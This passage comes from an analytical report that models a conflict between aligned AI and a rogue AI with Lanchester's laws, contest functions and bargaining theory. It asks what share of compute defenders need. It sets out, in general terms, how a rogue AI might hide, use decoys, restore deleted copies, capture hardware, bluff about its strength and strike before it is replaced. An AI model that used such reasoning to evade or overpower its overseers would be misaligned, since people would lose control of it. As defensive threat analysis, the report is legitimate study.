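| 1,000,000 | 4,472 | 99.8% |

An aligned side with 90 units against 10 wins only if there are fewer than 405 computers to search. With 99 against 1, it wins if there are fewer than about 4,900.

These results depend on the size of the forces as well as their ratio. At a ratio of 9 to 1, 90 aligned units lose to ten rogue units hidden among 10,000 computers, but 9,000 aligned units beat 1,000 rogue units hidden among the same computers, because a tenth of their checks find a rogue unit. If the number of hiding places also grew a hundredfold, the larger aligned force would lose too. Under Deitchman's model, no share of compute is enough by itself to make the aligned side safe, and the aligned side also has to know how many places the rogue side could be hiding in.

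Victory over a hidden enemy is also slow. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) points out that guerrillas who win in Deitchman's model destroy the regular army in a finite time, whereas a winning regular army only brings the number of guerrillas ever closer to zero. Blind fire hits less often as targets become scarcer. Because the number of real guerrillas is a whole number, a random search does eventually find the last one, but finding the last of ten takes longer on average than finding the first six. An aligned side would have to continue to the end if it wanted to destroy every copy of a rogue AI, but it could stop well before then if it only wanted to contain the AI.

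A methodical search would be faster than a random one if the rogue copies stayed where they were, but software can move to a computer that the aligned side has already checked. Each check also takes longer because the aligned side has to be careful with computers that belong to innocent people and can't simply wipe them all.

Deitchman concluded that guerrillas could defeat a regular force that had more men and better weapons. The regulars could win with the right weapons, tactics and group sizes, but he thought the high ratios of regulars to guerrillas in successful campaigns would be "extremely difficult to reduce". *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (2011) uses a similar assumption to model uprisings, where even a large attacker struggles against a small force spread through the population.

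### How well the laws describe real battles

Lanchester applied his theory to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar. MacKay points to the Second World War battles of Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk for detailed comparisons with data. J. H. Engel titled his 1954 paper on Iwo Jima *A verification of Lanchester's law*, but MacKay, citing later work by Lucas and Turkes on Kursk and the Ardennes, says that the fit "seems not to be so good".

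He isn't surprised by this, because the model describes constant slaughter without tactics, and nobody keeps accurate records in those conditions. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of smaller fights. This explanation is reasonable, but it means historians have little chance of testing the square law in the conditions where it should work best.

Other researchers have let the data choose the law. Bracken, who studied the Ardennes campaign, proposed equations in which a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers raised to a power p and on its own numbers raised to a power q:

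dA/dt = −bAᑫBᵖ

dB/dt = −aAᵖBᑫ

A side's strength is then its effectiveness times its numbers raised to the power 1 + p − q. This power is 2 under the square law (p = 1, q = 0) and 1 under blind fire (p = 1, q = 1).

MacKay reports that Hartley's analysis of a range of battles suggested p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, which gives a power of only 0.7. With those values, a side's own numbers affect its losses more than the enemy's do, and greater size gives less advantage than even the linear law predicts. The break-even effectiveness would be about 4.7 at 90 to 10 and about 25 at 99 to 1.

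Applying these figures directly to AI would be a mistake. MacKay says that researchers have found an enormous variety of best-fitting powers, depending on the battle and on how they measure numbers and effectiveness. MacKay also says that this kind of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle. Another problem is that commanders choose when to fight. An outnumbered general who accepts battle often has an advantage that the headcount leaves out, such as prepared positions, which would make numbers look less valuable than they are.

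The historical evidence counts against treating the square law as the normal case. The law describes a limit that a force might approach in open combat, when all its units can fire and the enemy can't hide. If an aligned side expected three times the rogue side's numbers to make up for a ninefold disadvantage in skill, it would be relying on a law that detailed battle data have not supported well.

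### RAND's study of cheap drones

Some defence analysts expect AI to make the square law more relevant. The Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* uses Lanchester's laws to explain the value of cheap drones. It says that with machine guns and artillery, a force twice the size became four times as deadly, instead of twice as deadly.

Burdette and six colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, make the most detailed recent argument in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). One of the four competitions is between quantity and quality. In the study's example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, 950 cheap drones defeat 300 advanced autonomous jets that are nine times as lethal.

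Under the square law, the drones win because their strength is 950², or 902,500, while the jets' is 9 × 300², or 810,000. About 304 drones survive. If the drones could attack only one at a time, the linear law would apply instead, and the jets would win with about 194 left. The example illustrates what follows from the square law, but is not evidence that air combat between drones would obey it.

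The study also uses the example of Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. In 1945, it had a lethality advantage of about 9 to 1 over the American propeller-driven P-51D Mustang. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs as Me 262s would have been enough to match them. According to ScienceBlog, the analysts think 9 to 1 is probably about as large a quality advantage as anyone can have over a sophisticated opponent.

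If that limit also applied to AI, a rogue side with 10% of the compute could just reach the 9-fold advantage in effectiveness it needed under the linear law, but it would fall far short of the 81-fold advantage it needed under the square law. With 1%, it would lose under both. But the limit comes from aircraft built by industrial rivals, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for software. An AI that finds one flaw in a program used by millions of computers might be thousands of times as effective as one that doesn't.

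AI also changes the cost of fielding a larger force. A robotic fighter similar to America's experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than a Chinese J-20 with a pilot. For the same money, a country could buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, and each J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective to compensate. The study suggests that a country that chooses quantity may now be able to overcome better weapons while spending less overall, whereas in the past it usually had to spend more.

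The same study gives reasons to expect that large forces will have trouble finding small ones. It describes AI systems that would control decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. Combining many sensors' reports into one picture is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case. The study concludes that a clever hider with cheap decoys could keep a much richer searcher guessing. This argument seems weaker than it sounds, because a problem that is very hard in the worst case can still be manageable in most real cases, and a searcher can often make do with an approximate answer.

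Lanchester's model can be used to calculate how much decoys add to a force's strength. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is the average effectiveness of its units times the square of their total number. If ten rogue units hide among 90 harmless decoys that the aligned side can't tell apart from them, their average effectiveness falls to a tenth but their number rises tenfold, so their strength is ten times what it was. To match 90 aligned units of equal effectiveness, the ten rogue units would need 800 decoys. A single rogue unit would need 9,800 decoys to match 99 aligned units. It might be practical to run that many fake computer processes, though not to build that many fake tanks.

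### Which law would fit AI systems

Applying these laws to a fight between AI systems over computer networks is conjecture, since nobody has data on such a fight. We can still ask which of the laws' assumptions would probably hold.

Some attacks do let many units combine against one. A thousand computers flooding a server with requests have roughly a thousand times the effect of one, much like aimed fire. A search for security flaws can work the same way if each copy of an AI examines a different part of the target. But copies of the same model will probably overlook the same flaws, and after one copy has found a way in, the others add little. Such attacks would follow the linear law or give the larger side even less of an advantage. When the owner of a data centre cooperates, one order can shut down every rogue copy inside it, so the number of attackers doesn't matter.

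Aligned AI would probably run mostly in large data centres with known owners and locations, whereas rogue AI would have reason to hide, like the guerrillas in Deitchman's model. Hiding becomes harder with size. At a 90 to 10 split, the rogue side would have the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s, and it probably couldn't keep that much hardware secret. A conflict at that scale might be closer to open battle, in which the aligned side could use its greater numbers. A much smaller rogue side would be more heavily outnumbered but harder to find.

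The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that losses are permanent, because someone with a backup can restart a deleted AI copy on the same machine. Suppose, as before, that 90 aligned units fight ten rogue ones and each unit disables one enemy every hundred hours, but now each disabled unit is restored after an hour on average. The rogue side loses about 0.9 units an hour and regains them at the same rate, so it keeps about 9.1 of its ten units running indefinitely. The aligned side wins only if restoring a unit takes longer than about eleven hours. At 99 to 1, it wins if restoring a unit takes longer than about one hour. The aligned side's advantage is eleven times larger in the second case, and the restoration time needed to win is eleven times shorter, not 121 times, so it depends on the ratio between the sides rather than the square of that ratio.

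Aligned forces could avoid this stalemate by taking away the hardware instead of deleting the copies. Hardware that one side loses may also go to the other, which never happens in Lanchester's equations. *Lanchester for cyber* (2013), which is cited in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025), combines his approach with a model of epidemics.

A simple version assumes that every unit a side loses joins its opponent:

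dA/dt = aA − bB

dB/dt = bB − aA

The total number of units never changes, and whichever side captures units faster at the start keeps growing until it has them all. The rogue side wins if bB is greater than aA, so when it is outnumbered 90 to 10, it breaks even if each of its units is nine times as effective as the majority's. The majority loses its squared advantage even though every unit can see and attack the enemy.

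Suppose ten rogue units are each 27 times as effective as their 90 aligned opponents, and each aligned unit still defeats one enemy every hundred hours. If defeated units are permanently removed, the rogue side destroys 2.7 units in the first hour and loses 0.9, but it runs out first because it started with only ten. If defeated units change sides, the rogue side gains 2.7 units and loses 0.9 in the first hour, and it controls all hundred within about ten hours.

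## The view that the weaker side gets more than its share

In Lanchester's equations, the stronger side always wins. Real conflicts also depend on luck, and economists allow for this with a contest success function, a formula that turns both sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. The most common version comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, which is competition for favours such as a government licence. If the two sides put in efforts A and B, side A's chance of winning is

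Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

The exponent m, the contest's decisiveness, sets how much an advantage in effort raises a side's chance of winning. If m is 1, each side's chance equals its share of the total effort, as in the proportional view. The smaller side's chance is greater than its share if m is below 1, and less if m is above 1.

| Decisiveness | Majority's chance at 90 to 10 | Majority's chance at 99 to 1 |
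|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99.99% |

Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that these percentages can also be shares of a prize that the two sides divide.

Decisiveness, m, is higher when luck matters less. Suppose each side's performance in a battle is its effort multiplied by a random number, and the better performance wins. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe how one distribution of random numbers leads to the formula with m = 1 and others lead to different values of m. According to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, as m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference, and as m grows without limit, the side with more effort always wins. Lanchester's laws correspond to the case where m grows without limit.

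Multiplying one side's term in the formula by a constant can also represent an edge, such as the advantage of defending. With a 90 to 10 split against it, the rogue side needs an edge of 9ᵐ for an even fight, which is 3 if m is 0.5, 9 if m is 1 and 81 if m is 2. A side with an edge of 81 would win 98.8% of contests against an opponent that puts in equal effort. If better skill works like extra effort instead, each unit on the rogue side has to be nine times as effective, whatever the value of m.

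### Ratios and differences

Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 which assumptions lead to which formula. One of them is that a contest between two sides depends only on their own efforts, and not on anyone else's. This would fail if, say, a neutral country's data centres gave rogue AI somewhere to hide. Another assumption then decides the formula, as *New contest success functions* (2014) explains. If doubling both sides' efforts never changes the odds, the result is Tullock's formula, which depends on the ratio between the efforts. If adding the same amount to both never changes the odds, the result depends on the difference between them, and side A's chance is

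1 / (1 + exp(k(B − A)))

where k plays a role similar to decisiveness. With k at 0.04, a value that Hirshleifer uses in his examples, 90 units have a 96% chance against 10. At the same ratio, 9 units have only a 58% chance against 1, while 900 are practically certain to beat 100. Someone who accepts this formula can't say what share of compute the aligned side needs without also knowing how much compute there is.

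Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits an open battlefield where everyone is well informed and weapons never lose their effectiveness, while the difference formula suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a winner who gets tired or distracted. A search for rogue AI seems closer to the second kind of conflict, and the difference formula is also more favorable to the weaker side. A side that makes no effort loses everything under the ratio formula if its opponent makes any, but it keeps something under the difference formula because the winner has trouble finding all the spoils. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other. The first player spends about 66 on the contest, and the second spends nothing but still gets 6.7% of the prize.

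When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no attempt to estimate any of these functions from data on armed conflict. Any figure for the decisiveness of a war between AI systems is therefore a guess. If a rogue side holds a tenth of the total compute, its chance of winning is 25% when m = 0.5 but 1.2% when m = 2.

### The paradox of power

This report has so far assumed that both sides put all their resources into the fight. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) argues that the richer side often chooses to put in only some of its resources, which lets the poorer side narrow the gap.

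In the model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything that the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and the fight decides who gets it. Suppose total resources are 1, the aligned side spends F on fighting and the rogue side spends G. With a decisiveness of 1, the aligned side can expect

F/(F + G) × (1 − F − G)

The first part is the aligned side's chance of winning, which rises as it fights more, and the second is the size of the pool, which shrinks. Calculus shows that the aligned side does best when (F + G)² = G, and the same working for the rogue side gives (F + G)² = F. Both conditions hold only if F and G are each a quarter. The two sides then have equal chances of winning, even if one began with 75% of the resources and the other with 25%.

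A rogue side with less than a quarter of the total resources can't spend that much on fighting, so it spends its whole share, r. The aligned side's best reply is to spend an amount F that still satisfies (F + r)² = r, which makes total spending on fighting √r. The rogue side's share of the product is r divided by √r, or √r. With 10% of the resources, it gets about 32% of the product, and with 1% it gets 10%.

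The richer side holds back because resources used for fighting can't produce anything to win. Suppose the aligned side has 90 units of resources and the rogue side has 10, all of which it uses to fight. The aligned side's best reply is to fight with 21.6 units and produce with the other 68.4. This gives it a 68% chance of winning and an expected product of 46.8 units. Doubling the units it fights with would raise its chance of winning to 81% but lower its expected product to 38. If it fought with all 90 units, its chance of winning would be 90%, but its expected product would be zero because neither side would have produced anything.

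The rogue side doesn't face this dilemma. Most of the prize is the other side's work, so the rogue side loses little by producing nothing, and it can expect 21.6 units, more than twice what it started with. At 99 to 1, the aligned side spends 9 of its 99 units on fighting, close to the tenth that Christiano assumed in his example of unequal spending.

Peaceful productivity can be a disadvantage. If both sides have equal resources but one is four times as productive, that side gives up more output for each unit it moves into fighting. By Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula, it ends up with only a third of total output. They connect this to the long periods of history in which kings and knights lived better than the people who grew their food.

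### When the paradox weakens

The weaker side's gain depends heavily on decisiveness. The next table gives the rogue side's share of the product when both sides choose how hard to fight, and its chance of winning if both put everything into the fight.

| Decisiveness | Rogue side has 10%, all-out fight | Rogue side has 10%, both sides choose | Rogue side has 1%, both sides choose |
|---|---|---|---|
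| 0.5 | 25% | 44% | 24% |
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 17% | 3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | 1.4% |

Hirshleifer found that the richer side improves its position only when decisiveness, m, is high enough. The threshold is roughly 3 when resources are split 90 to 10, and between 3 and 4 when they are split 99 to 1.

The richer side also has less reason to hold back if its survival is at stake. An aligned side that expected to be wiped out if it lost wouldn't keep three quarters of its compute on ordinary work to protect its income. Against a rogue side that fights with 10 units, it would need 90 units for a 90% chance of winning if m is 1, but only 30 if m is 2. A 99% chance would take 990 units if m is 1, 99.5 if m is 2, and about 46 if m is 3. The aligned side has only 90, so a 9 to 1 advantage isn't enough for near-certain safety unless the contest is quite decisive, even if it fights with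 everything. With 99 units against 1, it can get a 99% chance by fighting with all of them if m is 1, or with only 10 if m is 2.

The assumption that everything goes into a common pool is hard to believe for AI. A rogue system that defeats its opponents might seize their data centres and money, but it can't seize what people have already used, such as a medical diagnosis or a meal. If half of each side's product were safe from seizure, the share going to a rogue side with 10% of the resources would fall from 32% to 22%, still more than double its share of the resources.

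The result also changes if each side's work makes the other's more valuable. Heley (2022) restates Hirshleifer's equations in *The Paradox of Power* and shows that the model represents this with an index that rises as two countries become more closely linked by trade. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say that with such links, the side with more resources is more likely to win.

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the paradox in laboratory experiments and found support for it. This is some evidence that people with less fight harder when they can take from people with more. But it is weak evidence about AI systems, which might not reason like experimental subjects, and about wars, where losing has much more serious consequences than in an experiment.

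The model also covers only a single round. If the two sides divided the product, kept their shares and played again, a rogue side that began with 1% would have 10% after one round, 32% after two and half after three. An aligned side that saw this coming would fight much harder in the first round. Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025) models this kind of long-run competition, treating power as an asset that players accumulate and that makes them more likely to win later conflicts. Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that sides that care enough about the future may start a war they would otherwise avoid, because winning now can improve their position for a long time.

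### Settling instead of fighting

A weaker side may be able to get more than its share without a war. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the paradox, both sides arm first and then decide whether to fight. Fighting destroys part of the product, so both do better if they divide the product according to their chances of winning. They still arm as heavily as they would for a war, because their weapons determine how much each can demand.

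The political scientist James Fearon based a general theory of war on this idea in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* If two sides fight over a pot of resources, the war destroys a fraction d of the pot and the winner takes the rest. A side with a chance p of winning can therefore expect p(1 − d) of the pot from war and should refuse any smaller offer.

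Suppose a rogue side has a 10% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. If they fight, the rogue side can expect 8% of the original resources and the aligned side 72%. Any deal that gives the rogue side between 8% and 28% is better for both than fighting. If they equally split the 20% saved by avoiding war, the rogue side gets 18%. With a 1% chance of winning, it would get nearly 11% under the same rule.

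The weaker side gets more than its share from an equal split of the savings from avoiding war because the aligned side has more to lose. War would destroy 20 points, 18 of which the aligned side could otherwise expect to get. The more destructive the war, the closer an equal split of the savings brings the two sides to half each. This gives a rogue AI a reason to invest in ways of doing damage, even ones that wouldn't help it win.

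The advantage disappears if the stronger side can win with few losses. Suppose the rogue side has a 10% chance of winning, but war would inflict losses worth 2% of the pot on the aligned side and 8% on the rogue side. A deal then has to give the rogue side between 2% and 12%. The midpoint is 7%, which is less than its chance of winning. Goldstein similarly limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power, because much stronger systems wouldn't need to bargain with people. An aligned side that could switch off a small rogue AI with almost no losses would also have no reason to offer it anything.

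### Barnett's case for a deal

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI models, expects misaligned AI to negotiate with humans rather than fight them to the end. His main reason is that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. Rational opponents fight when they are uncertain about each other's strength, can't trust each other to keep a promise or want something they can't divide, and he sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between humans and AI. Still, if AI as important as the Industrial Revolution arrives this century, he thinks there is about a 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction.

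Barnett is discussing AI that could defeat humanity, so humans are the weaker side and the bargaining model works in their favour. One reply is that they might still get very little. An AI has no reason to give people more than it would lose by fighting and defeating them, and that loss could be small. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would take up around 4% of the world's land, and they would need much more to grow food. Both sides could prefer a deal that gave humans very little to war, but it could still leave most people far worse off than they are now.

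Humanity is also unlikely to negotiate as one side. A rogue AI could make a separate deal with a government that wanted help against its rivals. If it escaped from an American company and allied with North Korea, that country's computers would count towards the rogue side, and some AI systems aligned with their users would be fighting for that side. A compute share measured before the conflict wouldn't reflect such an alliance.

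When rogue AI is the weaker side, as in the two test cases, a successful negotiation leaves it alive with more than its share. The aligned side would still have most of the world's resources, but it would have contained the rogue AI only if the deal lasted.

### Hidden strength

Goldstein is less hopeful than Barnett about avoiding war. His first concern is that the sides may disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose again that a war would destroy 20% of the pot. The aligned side thinks the rogue side has a 10% chance of winning, so it will offer at most 28%. The rogue side thinks its chance is 40%, so it won't accept less than 32%. No deal satisfies both, though one would if they agreed on the odds.

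Mistaken estimates of who would win are more likely to cause a war when the war would destroy less. If it would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the two sides' estimates of one side's chance of winning have to differ by more than 25 percentage points to rule out a deal. If it would destroy only 5%, a difference of just over five points is enough.

Goldstein thinks AI makes such disagreements more likely. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test, and there are no past wars with AI to learn from. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in conditions their developers didn't test. Many people doubt that AI could ever be an independent opponent, so they may be too sure of victory to see any reason to bargain.

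If the aligned side underestimates a rogue AI, the AI may be unable to prove its strength without becoming weaker. If its strength comes from a flaw it has found in the aligned side's software, demonstrating the flaw lets that side repair it. If its strength comes from hidden compute, revealing where the hardware is lets the aligned side cut the power. The aligned side will suspect that any claim made without proof is a bluff.

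Some of these problems should be smaller when aligned AI systems are on the human side, a case Goldstein doesn't consider. A developer with a copy of the rogue model could test it and estimate its skill much better than people could by watching its behaviour. But testing the copy wouldn't show how much hardware the rogue side had. Suppose it had 10% of the world's compute and the aligned side believed it had 1%. With a decisiveness of 1, the two sides' estimates of the rogue side's chance of winning would differ by nine percentage points, enough to prevent a deal if war would destroy less than about 8% of the pot.

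### A changing balance of power

Even two sides that agree about the odds may fight if they expect the odds to change. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and a war this year would destroy 10% of both. The rogue side has a 1% chance of winning now but would have a 50% chance next year. By fighting now, the aligned side can expect 0.99 × 0.9 × 2, or about 1.78.

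If the aligned side keeps the peace, it can get at most 1 this year, even if the rogue side gives up everything. Next year, the rogue side could expect 0.45 from a war and would insist on at least that much, leaving the aligned side with at most 0.55. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.55, so the aligned side does better by attacking now. The rogue side would gain by promising to ask for less next year, but nobody could make it keep the promise. In this example, the aligned side should attack whenever it expects the rogue side's chance of winning next year to be above about 24%.

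Goldstein expects the balance of power to change because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may improve themselves. He cites historical research suggesting that fast or sudden changes are the most dangerous, since the side losing power has little time to find allies or negotiate. He gives Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as one example of a country acting before a rival could become stronger.

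If a rogue AI can't get more hardware, its share of compute shrinks each year as the world builds more chips. It may therefore prefer to attack while it still has 1%, or to demand a settlement while it can still do enough damage that its opponents would rather agree than fight.

Some bargains change the balance of power between the two sides. Goldstein compares AI to the Golan Heights, where no division would have been stable because the high ground gave a military advantage to whoever held it. An agreement that let an AI improve itself would make it stronger, and one that gave humans an off switch would make it weaker. Dividing compute has the same problem, because each side can use its share to fight for the rest. In the earlier example, a rogue side with a 10% chance of winning could settle for 18% of the pot. If the pot were the world's compute, and the rogue side's chance of winning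 rose to match its new share, it could then negotiate a new settlement worth about 24%.

### Limiting a war

If war breaks out, both sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein gives an example in which each gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

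Human armies often limit a war without an explicit agreement by keeping to an obvious limit, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits focal points. They work best when both sides have similar things to protect, but AI may have no cities or civilians of its own. Its data centres may also be inside human cities, so attacking them would endanger people.

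Goldstein proposes creating similarities where none exist, for example by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computer cluster that humans would destroy if the city were destroyed. He also suggests better tests of AI abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, and property rights that would let AI systems trade with people. A known territory would make it easier to keep a settlement with a rogue AI, because the aligned side could count the AI's hardware and see whether it was growing. But the AI would have to give up hiding, which may be its main source of strength, and trust the stronger side not to attack.

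## The view that a small foothold can be enough

A rogue AI that expected to win by hiding would have no reason to accept such a deal. Several writers on AI risk think it might well win. In their view, even if aligned AI held 99.99% of the world's compute, a rogue AI could defeat everyone else from a foothold, meaning a small amount of compute that it runs on without the owner's consent or knowledge.

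The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If each chip counts as one H100-equivalent, eight are one two-millionth of the roughly 16 million in operation at the end of 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit this low because "nobody knows how to calculate the fatal number", in a passage quoted by *Book Review*, a long online review. The limit is a safety margin rather than an estimate, and they accept that humanity might survive a higher one.

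Others reach similar conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) argues that good AGIs would often fail to protect the world from bad ones. His reasons include the attacker's advantage, people's reluctance to trust even good AGIs, and limits on the defenders' resources. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues that whoever attacks first will probably win.

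These writers rely on four claims: destruction takes fewer resources than protection, a hidden rival can wait and grow, law and caution hold defenders back, and one more capable AI can beat many less capable ones. The share of compute that the aligned side needs depends on which of these claims are true. Some of them, if true, would reduce the importance of the starting share much more than others would.

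### Destruction is cheaper than protection

An AI guarding a house can't wait to be attacked before it responds, because the first attack might disable it. *Michael Thiessen's Shortform* concludes that the AI would have to monitor and control a part of the world far larger than the house, possibly all of it.

If defenders need c units of compute to cancel out each unit that attackers use, they need c/(c + 1) of the total compute. That share is 90% if c is 9, 99% if c is 99, and 99.9999% if c is a million. So when attacking takes much less compute than defending, defenders may need a very large share, but some share below 100% is still enough.

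The share of compute matters less if an attack takes a fixed amount of compute that the defenders can't increase. If a catastrophic attack took 1,600 H100-equivalents, a rogue side with 0.01% of the world's 16 million could carry it out. Once the world's compute had doubled, 0.005% would be enough.

People who doubt that AI will favour attackers often point to history. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet and no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberattacks. Yearly deaths in war have ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people since 1400, with almost no overall trend, even though armies went from swords to aircraft. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable rise in biological attacks. This may be because attackers also have to defend. An invader has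 to hold the land it conquers, and a rogue AI would have to protect its own computers, which the aligned side could destroy with few resources once it found them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Deaths in war depend on how long people are willing to keep fighting as well as on which side the weapons favour. The First World War was one of the deadliest wars even though it strongly favoured defenders. Losses on the internet may look modest because people put valuable things online only when they can protect them. The balance between attack and defence has also changed at times. During the Second World War, teams of codebreakers could read enemy messages, whereas today anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break directly. That change helped defenders, but it shows that large changes are possible. Even if the balance always returns to its old level, a single swing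 could be large enough to end civilisation.

Even a stable average might not protect the aligned side, because attackers can choose how to attack. Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, worries about conflicts where the decisive technology favours either attackers or the smarter side, and can be developed cheaply or quietly. He thinks adverse selection makes this likely, since out of all the possible technologies, the dangerous ones would decide the conflict. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, similarly warn that many good defences may not help if winning in a single domain is enough for a takeover.

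One reply is that progress in AI would improve defences too. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a scenario in which nanobots are an emerging technology by 2030, arguing that a world so advanced should also be able to deploy protective measures widely, such as sequencing viruses in real time to detect a new disease early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied on the discussion page *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that he would agree if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones.

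Another reader on that page pointed out that misaligned AIs asked to build a crucial defence could fail to build it, or build it badly. Buterin's argument is therefore stronger when aligned AI has 90% or 99% of the compute than in the scenario he was criticising, but it still depends on people knowing which AIs are aligned. The same reader doubted that having more AI companies would help, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

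Causing a catastrophe is also different from taking control. A rogue AI that killed the people who ran its power stations might soon have no electricity, unless it had already built machines to replace them. A commenter on Herd's post adds that an attacker who wins but can't stop others from building new AI will eventually be displaced by it. If the aligned side's goal is to prevent any catastrophe, an attack that takes few resources could defeat it even if it holds 99% of the compute. If the goal is to keep most of the world's resources, a rogue AI would need to be able to hold what it took as well as cause destruction.

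### A rival that hides and grows

The Washington exercise described earlier, in which players shut down AI worldwide, illustrates how hiding might help a rogue AI. One participant, David Krueger, is a former Cambridge professor who spent six months helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

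The players included well-known AI thinkers and current and former senior officials. The AI went rogue so openly that they had as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. It was left with only a few scattered computers, but the players still judged that they had lost. Krueger later commented that people can't stop a rogue AI from improving itself or taking over unless they track down or contain all the copies.

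The players had no AI of their own left to search for the rogue one. They could have shut down almost all hardware and still held a large majority of the running compute, provided they had AI they trusted to run on what they kept. If the rogue AI had 100 H100-equivalents left, the players would have needed only 900 for a 9 to 1 advantage, and only 9,900, or about 0.06% of the 16 million, for 99 to 1. In Krueger's account, they behaved as if they had plenty of time to build AI that they understood and could control.

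Herd is less worried about AI that escapes its owners than about AI that obeys them. He imagines a world where many groups control AGIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. Sooner or later, somebody tells an AGI to hide, build up its abilities and take over. He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played once, where everyone would be better off if nobody attacked but each player fears that another will attack first. More ethical people would probably hold back, so the worst person with an AGI might well be the first to order a takeover.

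Such an AGI would count as aligned until its owner gave the order, so even an aligned share of 100% wouldn't rule out an attack. The number of owners would matter more. If each had a 0.5% chance of attacking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 4% with nine owners and 39% with a hundred. Herd compares AGI to nuclear weapons because the world has survived them so far with only nine countries involved. He thinks humanity could survive for a while if a handful of governments controlled the AGIs, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate. One possibility he considers is a coalition of AGIs that watches everyone, preferably through a system that protects privacy.

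If a hidden AI can keep growing, its starting share of compute mostly affects how long it needs to catch up. With the world's total fixed at 16 million H100-equivalents, a rogue AI that started with eight would need about 20 doublings to reach half, while one that started with 1%, or 20,000 times as much, would need fewer than six. The roughly 14 extra doublings give defenders more chances to find the smaller AI, and how much that helps depends on how fast it grows and how well it can hide its growth.

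Waiting is also risky for the AI, because developers may train better models for the aligned side while it hides. Barten and Martin cite the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to go rogue as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such an AI would be more likely to attack while it was weak, which could warn people and give them time to prepare for stronger ones.

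The commenter who raised the problem of later rivals also saw a tension in Herd's argument. Herd expects the first attack to win, but he also expects the first group with AGI to struggle to carry out a "pivotal act", one that stops anyone else from building AGI. If an attack can defeat every rival and prevent new ones, a pivotal act must be possible too. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult, and that responsible people may delay because it would be bloody. This partly resolves the tension, but it also means that the aligned side would have a chance to act before a hostile group did, so its safety would depend on how it used that early lead as well as on its share of compute.

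### Law, caution and human approval

Defending AIs would usually have to obey the law, while a rogue AI could break it. Barten and Martin point out that a rogue AI could spread to every server it could hack into and use money from stolen accounts. An aligned AI would answer to people or companies that are liable for what it does, so it would often need permission to act.

They consider five kinds of organisation that might run a defensive AI. A private security company could protect its clients' computers but would have few powers over anyone else's. A police AI would have wider powers, but only inside its own country and only after somebody broke the law. An army could act abroad at the risk of starting a war, and a secret service would run the same risk if anyone discovered what it had done. An AI that took over the functions of the state could do anything the constitution allowed, but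 people might not accept it. The owner of a dangerous AI could refuse to let anyone shut it down, either because they didn't believe it was dangerous or because they wanted it to take over.

These restrictions limit how much of its compute the aligned side can use. Suppose the law allows only one in twenty of its systems to act against the rogue AI. If the aligned side holds 90% of all compute, it can use only 4.5% against the rogue side's 10%, which is less than half as much. If it holds 99%, it can still use almost five times as much as the rogue side.

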